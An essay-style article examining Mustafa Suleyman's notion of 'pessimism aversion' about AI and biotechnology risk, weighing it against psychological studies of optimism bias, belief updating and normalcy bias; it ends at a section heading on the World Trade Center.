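# Pessimism aversion among technologists as an obstacle to confronting AI risk

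## What Suleyman means by pessimism aversion

Pessimism aversion is a tendency to ignore, play down or reject accounts of the future that seem too negative. The British technology entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman named it in a 2023 book and used it to explain why the people who build and govern technology have, in his view, failed to face the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) and synthetic biology. He thinks elites are especially prone to it. He classes it as a variant of optimism bias, the habit of expecting one's own future to be better than the evidence warrants.

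Suleyman is himself one of the technologists he describes as averse to pessimism. He dropped out of Oxford to help start a telephone counselling service, and later worked on human rights policy for the mayor of London. In 2010 he founded DeepMind with Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, aiming to reproduce human intelligence in software. Google bought the company in 2014. Suleyman ran DeepMind's applied work for some years, then became a vice president at Google, and left in 2022 to co-found Inflection AI, a chatbot company. In March 2024 Microsoft made him head of its new Microsoft AI division. He still held the post in November, according to *Microsoft AI CEO Says He's Open to Agents Deserving Rights* (Landymore, 2026).

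*The Coming Wave* (2023), which Suleyman wrote with Michael Bhaskar and narrates in the first person, treats AI together with synthetic biology, the design and re-engineering of living organisms. Suleyman and Bhaskar argue from history that useful technologies get cheaper and easier to use, and then spread. If AI and synthetic biology do the same, many people will hold very dangerous tools. Suleyman wants what he calls containment, the ability to monitor, restrict, control and, if necessary, shut down a technology, but he doubts that anyone can achieve it. He sees danger whichever way societies turn, because unchecked spread invites catastrophe, strict control may require mass surveillance, and giving up new technology risks stagnation and collapse.

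A reader can accept all of that without accepting any claim about psychology. Khooshabeh and Underwood (2025), in a review also titled *The Coming Wave*, call Suleyman's assessment of the containment problem "spot on" but dispute his reliance on the nation-state. They do not use the concept of pessimism aversion.

AI risk covers several kinds of harm. One is misuse, in which criminals, terrorists or governments use AI to break into computer systems, spread false information or design weapons. Accidents happen when a system fails, or does something its makers did not intend, where failure can do serious harm. AI can cause social disruption even when it works as designed, if it destroys jobs faster than people can find new ones or gives a few companies great power. Loss of control, the hardest to picture, means that people can no longer correct or switch off systems that have become more capable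 than they are. Suleyman's list of extreme outcomes includes cyberattacks, automated wars, engineered pandemics and a world subject to forces that nobody can explain.

He writes that each of these extreme outcomes may be unlikely, but that even a slim chance of them needs urgent attention. People buy insurance for the same reason. A one-in-a-thousand chance of an event that would kill a billion people amounts, on average, to a million deaths. To disagree with him, a critic would therefore have to argue that the chance is much lower still, or that precautions would do more harm than good. Human extinction is not his main concern. The existential threat he describes in the first chapter is to nation-states, and in the month the book came out Fortune (2023) reported that he thought AI's existential threat a "bonkers distraction".

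### The boardroom and the seminar

Suleyman sets out the idea in a section of chapter 1 called "The Trap" and bases it on two meetings he attended. At the first, a few years after he founded DeepMind, he showed slides about the long-term effects of AI to a dozen prominent founders, chief executives and technologists in a boardroom on the American West Coast. He told them that AI might bring massive invasions of privacy, a flood of misinformation or new cyberweapons.

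His fullest argument was about jobs. Automation first makes particular tasks more efficient, then makes whole roles redundant, and eventually leaves industries needing far fewer workers. Over the next few decades, AI would do this to routine mental work, long before robots did it to physical work. In the past, new jobs had appeared as old ones vanished, but he asked what would happen if AI could do most of the new ones too. His last slide showed a still from *The Simpsons* in which the townspeople charge forward with clubs and torches, and he told the room that the pitchforks were coming for the makers of technology.

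Suleyman says the audience stared blankly and then dismissed the warning. They asked why economic indicators showed no sign of what he was warning about. They said AI would create new demand, and therefore new jobs, and would make workers more productive. They conceded there were some risks but thought they weren't too bad, because people are smart and have always found solutions.

Most of this consists of arguments, some better than others. The question about economic indicators is a fair request for evidence, though a forecast about coming decades need not show up in current figures. Suleyman accepts that technology has created new jobs in the past, but he and the room disagree about whether people would still do the new jobs better or more cheaply than machines. *Microsoft AI CEO says AI will take over mundane tasks* (Okemwa, 2026) reported that in June 2026 Suleyman expected AI to automate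 mundane tasks but not to take over white-collar jobs within 18 months. The weakest reply is that people always find solutions, because one could say that in response to any warning. Nobody in his account specifically addresses privacy, misinformation or cyberweapons. A person could offer all these replies calmly and in good faith, or use the same words to avoid an unwelcome thought.

The other meeting was a seminar on technology risks at a well-known university, shortly before the COVID-19 pandemic. A professor with more than twenty years' experience described the falling price of DNA synthesisers, machines that print strands of DNA to order. They cost a few tens of thousands of dollars and fit on a bench in a garage. Anyone with graduate-level training in biology, or enough enthusiasm to learn online, could use one, order more DNA from a supplier and assemble it at home. Such a person might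 soon make a pathogen more contagious and lethal than any in nature, perhaps one that spread without symptoms or resisted treatment. The professor concluded that a single person today probably "has the capacity to kill a billion people" and needs only the motive.

Suleyman remembers people squirming and coughing, then raising objections. They said that effective controls must exist, that such diseases must be difficult to create, and that surely someone could lock down the databases or secure the hardware. The talk had shaken him, but he stayed silent. That evening he went out to dinner with everyone else, and they all chatted as normal.

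Suleyman describes the attendees' reaction as a refusal to accept what the professor had shown. But the objection that dangerous pathogens are difficult to create is a factual claim that a biologist could check, and if true, it lowers the risk. The remark that someone could secure the hardware is closer to a proposal, since it presupposes that the hardware is not secure now and that securing it would help. People who wanted to reduce the danger would say the same. Naming these safeguards without ever asking whether anyone had put them in place would count against the attendees, but Suleyman does not report whether anyone asked or what the professor answered. The professor's conclusion also leaves open how many people have both the skill and the wish to kill on that scale. The size of the risk depends on that number, and a listener could accept everything about the machines and still doubt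 that it is large.

These scenes are weak evidence. Suleyman is recalling them years later, he names no one else who was present, and there is no other account to compare with his. He does present them as typical, saying in a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives careers advice, that he had met pessimism aversion throughout his career. Still, only the boardroom scene is about AI, and no one in either meeting rejected a forecast that people would lose control of it.

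### Fear, optimism and disagreement

The book gives three slightly different definitions of pessimism aversion. The glossary entry, which also appears online in The Coming Wave's *Glossary*, defines it as behaviour in which people, "particularly elites", ignore, downplay or reject narratives they see as overly negative. Under this definition, the narrative need not be true or even well supported, so someone who correctly dismisses a false alarm also fits.

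In "The Trap", Suleyman and Bhaskar define pessimism aversion more narrowly, as the misguided analysis that arises when a fear of confronting dark realities overwhelms a person, together with the resulting tendency to look away. By this definition, the person has to be mistaken, and fear has to be the reason. Two pages later, they leave out the misguided analysis and describe pessimism aversion as "an ingrained gut refusal to accept the possibility of seriously destabilizing outcomes".

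A critic needs more evidence to apply one of Suleyman's definitions than the other. Cases that fit the glossary definition are easy to find, but they don't show that anyone is at fault. To apply the definition based on fear, the critic must show that the forecast deserved belief and that people rejected it out of fear, rather than because they read the evidence differently. Suleyman moves between the two without saying so, which can make behaviour that fits the loose definition seem to confirm the strict one.

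Calling the tendency a variant of optimism bias adds a further difficulty, because some of the behavior Suleyman describes looks more like fear. An optimist in this sense can discuss a catastrophe cheerfully but puts its probability too low. A frightened person avoids the discussion and may privately think the catastrophe quite likely. The boardroom looks more like optimism, or plain disagreement, since Suleyman mentions blank stares there and no sign of distress. The seminar, where people squirmed and coughed, looks more like fear. He gives both reactions the same name, but they may need different remedies, since better estimates might help an optimist and would do little for someone who is trying not to hear them.

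He also describes a second fear, that taking the dangers seriously could bring on a crippling sense that everything is futile. This fear of one's own helplessness is different from fear of the catastrophe, and it would most affect people who already believed the forecast.

### Agreement without action, and Suleyman's own case

Besides open disbelievers, Suleyman accuses many people who "fully embrace the growing critiques of technology" but nod along and take no action, confident that society will manage as it always has. This extends the idea well beyond the boardroom executives, who rejected a forecast, to people who accept the criticism, at least in words. The definition still fits them if their acceptance is shallow, and Suleyman does suggest that such people cope with change only superficially. But then only action, not agreement or disagreement with him, would show that a person is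 free of pessimism aversion, and he does not say how much action is enough.

He writes that he too has had the feeling throughout his career and was stuck in this half-world "for too long". His public statements before the book were mixed. Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman (2015), in *General Purpose Learning Machines*, wrote that they had long been urging people to think seriously about the safety and ethics of AI. According to Business Insider's *Google*, a report on a talk he gave in 2015, Suleyman assured his audience that developers build AI with limits and controls that stop it doing harm. In the book, he writes that he had also argued his case behind closed doors many times over the previous decade. So he was warning people in private during at least some of the years when, by his own account, he was also looking away from the risks.

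This confession is better evidence than his reading of other people's faces, because he has some access to his own motives. He reports that a talk shook him, but he kept quiet, acted that evening as though nothing had happened, and was troubled by the talk for months. One person's memory cannot establish how common the experience is, but it makes it believable that someone can find a warning convincing and still avoid confronting it.

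Suleyman also invites his readers to refute him. He says he wants to remain open to better interpretations and would like nothing more than to be proved wrong about whether containment is possible, but he does not put his psychological diagnosis up for refutation in the same way. On the next page he lists what sceptics will say: that change comes in small steps, that this is one more cycle of hype, that societies cope with crises well, that his view of human nature is too dark, and that past prophets of doom were wrong. In the next sentence he begins to define pessimism aversion as an emotional response. He argues against several of these objections elsewhere in the book, but here he offers a diagnosis where a reader would expect a reply, and a sceptic may fairly wonder whether trying to refute him will be taken as a sign of pessimism aversion. He is franker about his own leanings, calling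 himself an optimist by default and admitting to bias on whether AI matters, since he has spent his career on it.

### Four claims and the evidence they need

"The Trap" makes four claims about pessimism aversion: it is an emotional reaction, nearly everyone has it, secure and powerful people have it most, and it causes inaction. Any of these could be true while the others were false, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

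Visible discomfort doesn't prove that emotion causes someone to reject a warning, because a person can squirm at a prediction and also have a sound objection to it. Psychologists would need to show that people treat bad news differently from equally surprising good news from an equally reliable source, or that they believe a warning more readily after being calmed, with the facts unchanged. In a discussion, the sign is how a sceptic responds to an answer. Someone who doubts the professor because pathogens are difficult to create ought to become more worried on learning that they are easy to create. If the sceptic instead moves straight on to another objection, and then another, there is more reason to suspect that emotion is behind the doubt.

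Suleyman writes that "pretty much everyone" has some version of this reaction. He compares it to an innate physiological response and argues that human beings are badly equipped to grasp change on this scale. Supporting this would require finding the reaction in many kinds of ordinary people, including those with no job, money or reputation at stake in technology. His claim is partly at odds with his own account of recent years, in which fears about technology have moved from the fringe into the mainstream and public scepticism has grown. Plenty of people evidently do not turn away from gloomy accounts of technology in general. The two are still compatible, because people can distrust technology companies without believing in engineered pandemics or the collapse of states.

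Suleyman's claim that elites are particularly prone to pessimism aversion is hard to reconcile with his claim that almost everyone has it. If nineteen people in twenty have the reaction, elites can exceed the rest by at most one in twenty, so the phrase "particularly elites" means very little. The two claims also rest on different explanations. An inborn limit of the human mind would not explain why a chief executive reacts differently from a bus driver. A stake in the present order would, and Suleyman also says that the reaction tends to come from people in secure and powerful positions who struggle to accept any real challenge to their world. The most charitable reading is that almost everyone has the disposition and that security and power strengthen it. That reading is coherent, but supporting it requires comparing how strongly elites and other people react.

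Everyone in Suleyman's scenes belongs to an elite, so the scenes can't show whether elites are more prone to pessimism aversion than other people. He works among founders, officials and professors, and would see most of his examples of any human failing in them. A proper test would present the same forecast to leaders and to other people and measure how strongly each group resisted it. It would also have to account for knowledge, because AI executives know more about AI than most people do, and if they worry less, the reason could be complacency or expertise. Telling which would require an independent way to judge whose estimates were closer to the truth.

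Inaction is the part of Suleyman's diagnosis that bears on policy, and it is the hardest part to establish. People may do nothing because they disbelieve the warning, because they believe it but cannot bear to think about it, or because they believe it but see nothing useful to do. Suleyman gives some support to the third explanation. His first chapter is titled "Containment Is Not Possible", and in it he writes that nobody yet has a plan for controlling what is coming. He says his slides ended with an appeal to make the future better, but he mentions no particular measure that he asked the room to adopt. People who left that boardroom and changed nothing may have been averse to pessimism, or they may not have known what he wanted them to do.

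Good evidence would show that, among people who had heard the same warning, believed it equally and had the same power to respond, those who avoided thinking about it did less. It would have to concern steps they could actually take, such as the safety coordination between leading laboratories that Suleyman called for in September 2026, according to *Microsoft AI chief* (Herrera, 2026). It would also have to rule out ordinary self-interest as the explanation. Suleyman says that rivalry between states, enormous financial rewards and an open research culture will keep developers racing ahead whatever regulators do, and a developer who felt no fear would still have those reasons to carry on.

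## Optimism bias and how people take in bad news

Some psychologists test for optimism bias by asking people to compare their own prospects with other people's. Others give people good or bad news about a risk and measure how much they change their minds. The experiments with news are closer to the situation Suleyman complains about, because the people in his boardroom and his seminar had just heard a warning.

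In the late 1970s the American psychologist Neil Weinstein asked 258 college students how their chances of experiencing 42 events compared with those of their classmates. The events included good ones, such as owning a home or living past 80, and bad ones, such as getting lung cancer or having a heart attack before 40. On average, the students rated their own chances as higher than their classmates' for good events and lower for bad ones. Weinstein published the result in 1980 and called it unrealistic optimism. Any one student might have been right, since a non-smoker does have a lower risk of lung cancer, but the students as a group could not have better chances than their own average.

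This inference is less secure than it looks, because unbiased people can give answers that look optimistic for purely statistical reasons, as Harris and Hahn (2011) showed in *Unrealistic optimism about future life events*. Suppose that five students in a hundred will get a certain disease, and that all hundred know in advance who they are. Then 95 of them truthfully answer that their risk is below average. In percentage points the differences cancel, because 95 students are 5 points below the average risk and five are 95 points above it. But students can't report a gap of 95 points on a questionnaire that runs from −3 (much less likely than average) to +3 (much more likely). If the 95 answer −1 and the five answer +3, the average answer is −0.8, so the group looks optimistic even though nobody in it is mistaken.

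The distortion is worst for rare events, which makes the idea harder to apply to catastrophes. Kruger and Burrus (2004), in *Egocentrism and Focalism in Unrealistic Optimism (and Pessimism)*, found that people think they are less likely than the average person to experience rare events, good or bad. As a result, they look optimistic about rare misfortunes and pessimistic about common ones. Kruger and Burrus attribute this partly to egocentrism, in which people think about their own chances and neglect everyone else's, and this doesn't require wishful thinking.

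Comparing personal risk with the average also doesn't work for a disaster that would strike everyone, because nobody can have a below-average risk of human extinction. Someone who believes an engineered pandemic is coming could still show Weinstein's kind of optimism by expecting to survive it, but the people in Suleyman's seminar raised doubts about the pandemic itself.

### The belief-update task

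In 2011 the neuroscientist Tali Sharot, working at University College London with Christoph Korn and Raymond Dolan, published an experiment that does not depend on comparison with others. A participant reads a short description of an unpleasant event, such as a burglary or card fraud, and estimates the chance that it will happen to them. The screen then shows how often the event happens to people of similar age and background, which is its base rate. After doing this for every event, 80 in the original version, the participant estimates each one again without seeing the base rates. A base rate counts as good news if it is lower than the first estimate and bad news if it is higher.

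Large surprises naturally produce large changes of mind. To allow for this, Kube, Huhn and Menzel (2025), in *Optimistic bias in updating beliefs about climate change*, divided each change by the size of the surprise:

update score = |second estimate − first estimate| ÷ |first estimate − base rate|

Someone who puts their chance of a burglary at 40%, learns that the base rate is 30% and revises to 31% has moved nine of the ten points toward the base rate, and scores 0.9. Someone who starts at 20%, sees the same 30% and revises to 24% has moved four of the ten points, and scores 0.4. Both first estimates were off by ten points, but the good news had more than twice the effect. A person who updates more on good news than on bad, on average across dozens of events, has an optimistic update bias. The formula uses only the size of the revision, so a participant who went from 20% down to 16% on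 seeing 30% would also score 0.4. Sharot's group avoids this by counting any move away from the base rate as negative.

A person shows bias if, over many events, they give less weight to worse-than-expected figures than to better-than-expected ones. A low score is not in itself a mistake, since someone without a car can sensibly ignore the rate of car theft.

Optimism bias weakens people's response to bad news but does not eliminate it. In *Optimistic update bias holds firm*, Garrett and Sharot (2017) asked 142 young Americans how likely they were to experience everyday events in the coming month, such as an argument with a relative. For unpleasant events, people changed their estimates by an average of 10.7 percentage points after good news and 6.6 after bad news. In an earlier experiment, reported in *How Robust Is the Optimistic Update Bias for Estimating Self-Risk* (2014), they found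 that participants remembered good and bad figures equally well. Participants in these studies looked at the bad news, remembered it and moved part of the way towards it, which is a much milder reaction than the gut refusal and tendency to look away that Suleyman describes.

### Whether the asymmetry is an artefact

In 2016 Punit Shah, Adam Harris, Ulrike Hahn and other psychologists argued that the asymmetry came mostly from the method. Garrett and Sharot wrote their 2017 paper in reply.

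One objection is that the task can label good news as bad. Suppose a woman puts her own chance of being robbed at 10% and the chance for someone like her at 40%. She then learns that the figure for people like her is 30%. The task counts this as bad news because 30% is higher than her estimate for herself. But robbery is rarer than she thought, so she has reason to feel safer.

Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives the revision she should make. It uses odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. She puts her own odds at 0.1 ÷ 0.9, or 0.11, and other people's at 0.4 ÷ 0.6, or 0.67, so she thinks her odds are one sixth of theirs. The true odds for others are 0.3 ÷ 0.7, or 0.43. A sixth of that is 0.07, which corresponds to a chance of about 7%, so she should lower her estimate from 10% to 7%. Under the standard scoring,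 she would then count as someone who heard bad news and moved the wrong way.

Researchers can fix this by asking people to estimate both their own risk and other people's, then labelling the news as good or bad by comparing it with their estimate for others. Garrett and Sharot had already done this in 2014, and a separate group led by Bojana Kuzmanovic did it in 2015. The asymmetry in people's estimates of their own risk remained in both experiments.

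Even with correct labels, an ideal reasoner can look optimistic or pessimistic in the task, depending on how risky they think their own life is. Suppose someone believes that their odds of some misfortune are half of other people's. If they thought the base rate was 40% and learn that it is 30%, their estimate of their own risk should fall from 25% to 17.6%, a drop of 7.4 points. If they had thought the base rate was 20%, their estimate should rise from 11.1% to 17.6%, an increase of 6.5 points. Both errors about the base rate are ten points, but the good news changes their estimate more, so they look optimistic. Someone who believes their odds are double other people's would look pessimistic, because the same arithmetic gives a drop of 11.0 points and a rise of 12.8.

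Shah and colleagues simulated 52 ideal reasoners, nearly all of whom thought themselves safer than average, and found an apparent optimism bias. Garrett and Sharot replied that real participants do not mostly think themselves safer than average. In their 2014 data, the ratio of a person's own odds to other people's averaged 1.12, not reliably different from 1. But a few large values can pull up an average of ratios, and in the same data 84% of participants put their own risk below the base rate overall. A better way to answer Shah and colleagues is to work out, for each person and each event, what an ideal reasoner with the same beliefs would have done.

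In *Valence-Dependent Belief Updating*, Kuzmanovic and Rigoux (2017) compared how 27 people updated their beliefs about 80 events with how a simulated Bayesian would have. The Bayesian moved 12.0 points after bad news and 11.0 after good news, while the people moved 6.5 and 7.5. People updated less than the Bayesian in both cases, but the gap was larger for bad news. This is the strongest evidence that the asymmetry is real, because ideal reasoning would have produced the opposite pattern.

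Even so, participants in this experiment may reasonably have found the bad news harder to believe because it involved higher rates of misfortune. Kuzmanovic and Rigoux had secretly set the base rates themselves to control the size of each surprise, and these rates averaged 59% in bad-news trials and 34% in good-news trials. Sixty percent of the participants said that some of the figures had looked odd. However, Garrett and Sharot had used real statistics in 2014, and when they reanalysed those data in 2017, they also found that people departed further from the Bayesian answer after bad news.

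If people are optimists, they should revise their estimates more when they learn that a pleasant event is more likely than they thought than when they learn it is less likely. Shah and colleagues found the reverse, which suggests that people may simply revise downwards more readily than upwards, whatever the event. Garrett and Sharot attributed this result to the choice of events. Most of the base rates were low, so first estimates that were too high tended to be further off than those that were too low, leaving more room for revision. They simulated a thousand experiments with participants who answered at random. With the base rates from Shah's experiments, the simulated participants appeared optimistic about unpleasant events and pessimistic about pleasant ones every time. With base rates centred on the middle of the scale, a false bias appeared in only 5% of the simulations, about what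 chance would produce. In their own experiment with centred base rates, people revised more after good news than bad news about pleasant events too, but by less than a point (8.7 against 7.8).

Burton, Harris, Shah and Hahn (2022) asked people about events they have no feelings about, and reported that people revised their estimates more when they learned an event was less likely than they had thought than when they learned it was more likely. If that were right, the same pattern for burglaries would be little evidence of optimism. Garrett and Sharot (2023), in *There is no belief update bias for neutral events*, tried to reproduce the finding with 100 people, using events such as buying laundry detergent in the next two weeks. In their main analyses they found no difference between upward and downward revisions. They also pointed out that the base rates in Burton's experiments averaged about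 30%, which again left more room for estimates to fall than to rise.

Their results are less conclusive than their title suggests. When they applied three more methods of analysis from Burton's paper to the new data, two showed people moving further upwards and one showed them moving further downwards, all to a statistically significant degree. When they pooled the data from all 500 of Burton's participants, one method out of four showed a clear downward bias. The other three gave p-values of 0.06 or 0.07, which narrowly miss the usual significance threshold of 0.05 and so are poor evidence that there is no effect.

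The result from Kuzmanovic and Rigoux carries extra weight because Sharot's group designed the task and wrote both replies to its critics. The asymmetry for personal risks is probably real, but it is modest, and its measured size depends a good deal on which events researchers choose and how they score the answers.

### What fear does to the bias

Fear is central to Suleyman's stricter definition of pessimism aversion, in which it leads people to look away from bad news. But when researchers ran the update task on frightened people, the results suggested that fear makes people take in bad news more readily.

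In *Updating Beliefs under Perceived Threat* (2018), Garrett, González-Garzón and colleagues told 19 participants that they would later give a speech on a surprise topic, on camera and in front of judges. Another 16 expected only to write a short essay that nobody would judge. Everyone then did the update task. The optimistic asymmetry disappeared in the group expecting to give a speech, and people with stronger signs of stress took in bad news better. The researchers found the same pattern among firefighters on duty, whose stress varied naturally.

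*Effects of experiencing the COVID-19 pandemic on optimistically biased belief updating* (Khalid, Morlaas and colleagues, 2025) compared 65 people in France who did the task during the restrictions of 2020 and 2021 with 58 who did it before the outbreak or after the emergency ended. The bias faded during the pandemic and was back by June 2022. It faded because people became less willing to believe good news, not because they became better at taking in bad news.

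If fear generally made people reject bad news, the asymmetry should have grown in both studies. But the London participants were afraid of a speech, while the questions were about burglary and fraud. People may turn away from a forecast that itself frightens them. Participants also couldn't avoid seeing the figure on the screen, whereas Suleyman's audience could change the subject. These experiments therefore don't show whether fear of AI makes people avoid the topic. Still, such avoidance is hard to treat as a variant of optimism bias, because the bias psychologists have measured is strongest in people who feel safe.

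### From personal risk to shared danger

Suleyman's forecasts are mostly about what will happen to societies, not to the listener personally. Garrett and Sharot's 2014 experiment bears directly on this difference. The 32 participants, aged 18 to 33, did the usual task with 80 unpleasant events, but they estimated how often each event happens in the population as well as their own risk. They made both estimates before and after seeing the true base rate.

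The researchers classified news as good or bad in two ways. In the first, news was good if the base rate was lower than the person's estimate of their own risk. In the second, it was good if the base rate was lower than the person's estimate of the base rate. Under both classifications, people changed their estimates of their own risk more after good news than after bad. They also changed their estimates of the base rate more after good news under the first classification, but under the second, this difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for people's initial beliefs.

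The second classification is the natural one for beliefs about the population, because those beliefs are about the world and the news shows whether it is better or worse than one thought. The disappearance of the asymmetry is therefore evidence against a general tendency to discount bad news about the world, but fairly weak evidence. Participants had tended to overestimate how common misfortunes are, so they received good news about 45 times and bad news about 31 times, and the asymmetry disappeared mainly when the researchers adjusted for that imbalance. With only 32 participants, they could also easily have missed a small bias.

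The choice of events also limits the result. Garrett and Sharot left out very rare and very common events, so every base rate lay between 10% and 70%. They had good reasons, since people judge tiny probabilities badly and the scale needs room for both overestimates and underestimates. But the experiment therefore included nothing like the unlikely, extreme outcomes on Suleyman's list.

People seem to extend optimism to others they care about. In *Concern for Others Leads to Vicarious Optimism*, Kappes, Faber and colleagues (2018) had participants estimate risks to a friend or a stranger, and found a similar bias on behalf of people who mattered to them. But a friend is one identifiable person, and most people do not feel the same way about their country's economy or the world's climate.

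Climate change is a better stand-in for AI because it is a shared danger that people know mainly through forecasts. Kube and colleagues gave people in Germany 20 scenarios describing harmful effects of climate change. Participants estimated how likely each effect was, saw a current scientific projection and estimated again. The 109 participants, more than half of them students, showed no optimistic asymmetry. About 43% gave more weight to good news and 48% to bad news. An earlier experiment by Kube's group also found no asymmetry.

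In a second study with 604 people, the asymmetry did appear, but it was small. The average gap between the response to good news and the response to bad news was about a sixth of a standard deviation (d = 0.16). About 47% of participants gave more weight to good news, 33% gave more weight to bad news and 20% treated the two alike. Kube and colleagues think the effect is real but too slight for small samples to reveal. Even so, more than half of these participants showed no optimistic bias about the climate, whereas Suleyman describes pessimism aversion as a reaction that "pretty much everyone" has.

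Four weeks later, 407 of the participants answered a 50-item questionnaire about their recent behaviour in areas such as energy use, transport and recycling. Those who had given more weight to good news reported slightly less environmentally friendly behaviour, even after the researchers accounted for their behaviour at the start. Earlier behaviour explained 40.7% of the differences between people, and adding the bias raised that to only 41.5%. The smaller study had found no link, and the researchers had not registered this analysis in advance, which leaves more room for a chance finding. The result also does not show that the bias caused the behaviour, since someone who dislikes giving up flights might welcome good news about the climate for that reason.

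Halfway through the task, Kube and colleagues randomly assigned participants to watch different videos. One group learned about biases in judging risk from a German science programme and then from part of a talk in which Sharot explains the optimistic update bias. Other groups watched a film about the threat of climate change, with or without advice on what to do about it. A control group watched a scene from the football comedy *Bend It Like Beckham*. Across the whole sample, the bias shrank over the second half of the task, but it did not shrink significantly more in any group than in the control group. None of the videos raised environmentally friendly behaviour significantly above the control group's level either. A few minutes of video is a weak test of whether teaching can reduce the bias, but the result gives little reason to hope that people will correct it once somebody has told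 them about it, as Suleyman tries to do for his readers.

The order of the questions may matter more. In Garrett and Sharot's 2014 experiment, people still showed a bias about their personal risk, but a smaller one, when they estimated how common an event was before estimating their own chance of it.

### Hopeful about oneself, gloomy about one's country

Surveys from the COVID-19 pandemic show how differently people can judge their own risk and other people's. For *Perceptions of personal and public risk*, Globig, Blain and Sharot (2022) surveyed 1,145 Americans in late March 2020. About 36% thought they were less likely to catch the virus than others of their age and gender, and 19% thought they were more likely. But 90% said the virus was a real danger to the health of the human population. When 683 of the respondents answered again a month later, 61% thought "a person" was likely to catch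 it, but only 31% thought they themselves were.

That gap does look like optimism bias, since the sample roughly mirrored the US population in age, gender and ethnicity, and should not have been so much safer than that population. Most respondents still accepted that the danger was serious, but thought they were less at risk than other people.

Globig and colleagues also asked about precautions such as keeping a distance from others and washing hands. People who saw the virus as a danger to humanity were more likely to comply, while their sense of their own risk made no reliable difference. If AI worked the same way, optimism about their own risk would not stop people from supporting precautions, as long as they believed AI endangered humanity. The evidence is limited, however, because people reported their own behaviour. About 98% of those who answered both surveys also counted as compliant,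 so the comparison depends on the few who did not.

A much larger series of surveys found the same gap in three countries. *Public perceptions of health and economic impacts during COVID-19* (Koller, Villinger and colleagues, 2025) drew on answers from 78,498 people in the United States, Britain and Germany between April 2020 and January 2022. About 31% called the pandemic's economic effect on themselves serious or very serious, while 78% said the same of its effect on their country and 81% of its effect on the world. These answers may not be biased, since a recession can badly damage a country while most of its people keep their jobs. They do show that large majorities in three rich countries were willing to say that something very bad was happening to their society.

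Pessimism about one's country is common in the West but not universal. Wang, Mert and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese anticipate their country's future to be as bright*, cite earlier research in which people in the United States, Canada, France, Britain and Turkey expected good things for themselves but bad things for their nation. In their own experiments, 226 students at Peking University and 220 other Chinese adults imagined events in the next week, in the next year and in 10 to 15 years. About half imagined their own future and the rest imagined China's. They rated how positive each event was from 1 to 7, and the average ratings for the two futures were similar. For 10 to 15 years ahead, the students' ratings averaged 5.4 for their own future and 5.7 for China's, while the other adults' ratings averaged about 5.8 for both.

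Wang and colleagues link the pattern in China to strong national identity, general satisfaction with the state of the country and a press that frames events positively. Each participant imagined only one of the two futures, so nobody had to compare their own future with their country's, though some may still have felt they ought to speak well of it. The researchers tested no Western group and collected their data in 2020, so the contrast between countries depends on comparing separate studies.

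The difference still matters for Suleyman's suggestion that pessimism aversion is something like an innate response. If people had an inborn resistance to dark forecasts about society, we would not expect so many in France and America to be gloomy about their country's future. Where people do expect a bright national future, as in China, their news and politics may explain it as well as their psychology does. Suleyman could answer that general gloom is easy, and that a person who grumbles about the state of the nation may still refuse to contemplate a particular catastrophe. That is possible, but such a refusal would be a much more specific reaction than a dislike of pessimism, and none of these surveys measured it.

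### How well the label fits AI

None of these experiments used forecasts about AI, so calling pessimism aversion a form of optimism bias is an analogy. It works best when the danger is personal. An office worker who hears that AI will probably replace people in that line of work is like a participant hearing about burglary, and may well discount the news a little. But Suleyman mostly told the executives in the boardroom about other people's jobs. The most direct threat to the executives themselves was the pitchforks on his last slide. Optimism bias could have led them to underrate that danger without changing their view of the labour market.

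The analogy is much weaker for dangers that would affect everyone, such as an engineered pandemic or a loss of human control over AI. The closest evidence is the climate research, where the bias was absent in the smaller sample and slight in the larger one. A slight average bias could make a group somewhat too hopeful, but it could not alone explain why nearly everyone in a room dismissed a warning, as Suleyman says his listeners did.

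Such a bias is also hard to measure for AI because nobody knows the true chance that people will lose control of it. In the update task, the researcher knows how common burglary is and can say how far a participant should have revised their estimate. Suppose a listener puts the chance of losing control of AI at 2%, hears an expert say 20% and revises to 4%. The listener has moved two of the eighteen points towards the expert's estimate, which gives a score of 0.11, but the reason may be doubt about the expert rather than optimism bias. Kube and colleagues had a milder form of this problem and used scientific projections in place of base rates. That is easier to defend for the climate, where the projections come from a long-established science, than for AI.

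A researcher could partly address this problem by giving participants both alarming and reassuring forecasts from the same experts, on questions where their initial estimates are equally far from the experts'. If participants moved further towards the reassuring forecasts, doubt about the experts could not easily explain the difference. The researcher would also have to ask separately about harm to the participant, their country and the world, and include neutral predictions to check whether people simply revise downwards more readily than upwards. Very small probabilities would remain a problem, because someone who starts at one in a thousand has almost no room to move down.

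Even a well-designed version would measure only what people believe. Participants are finished once they give a second estimate, but someone who hears a flood warning, or a talk like the one Suleyman heard about DNA synthesisers, also has to decide whether to act on it.

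## Normalcy bias and the avoidance of warnings

Normalcy bias is the tendency to disbelieve or minimise a warning because one assumes that things will go on as usual. The idea comes from disaster research. In a 1986 review of that research, the sociologist Thomas Drabek wrote that people first respond to a disaster warning with disbelief. *The continuity principle* (Omer and Alon, 1994) described normalcy bias as underestimating either the probability of a disaster or the disruption it would bring.

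An optimist expects things to turn out well, whereas someone with normalcy bias expects them to stay as they are, even if they are bad. A family that has lived through years of shelling may expect more of the same and ignore a warning of invasion. The same expectation could have prompted the question in Suleyman's boardroom about why economic indicators showed no sign of trouble.

Some writers stretch the term "normalcy bias" further. *Cognitive biases*, an article from the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction, applies it to drivers who enter floodwater because they saw others do so. These drivers are copying other people and may not believe that the road is safe.

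### From hearing a warning to acting on it

In 1990 the researchers Dennis Mileti and John Sorensen reviewed what was known about public warnings and described how people typically respond. People first have to notice a warning, then understand it, believe it and decide that it applies to them. They usually also check it with others before they act.

People may stay at home after a flood warning for several reasons, so an observer who knows only that they stayed cannot tell which of them, if any, have normalcy bias. One family may not have heard the warning on the radio. Another may have heard it but not believed it, and a third may have believed it but thought their street was high enough to escape. Even a family that thinks it is in danger will probably ring a neighbour or go and look at the river before packing the car, so it may still be at home an hour later.

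Disaster researchers use the term "milling" for checking with other sources before acting on a warning. *How to Get Out Alive* (Ripley, 2005), an article in Time magazine, reports Drabek's finding that most people who are told to leave before a hurricane or flood consult four or more sources first. The disaster researcher Michael Lindell told Ripley that disbelief is the most reasonable first reaction, because most people go their whole lives without a disaster. His argument applies to the first moments of an emergency, before anyone has looked into it, and gets weaker as the evidence comes in.

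### Leaving the World Trade Center

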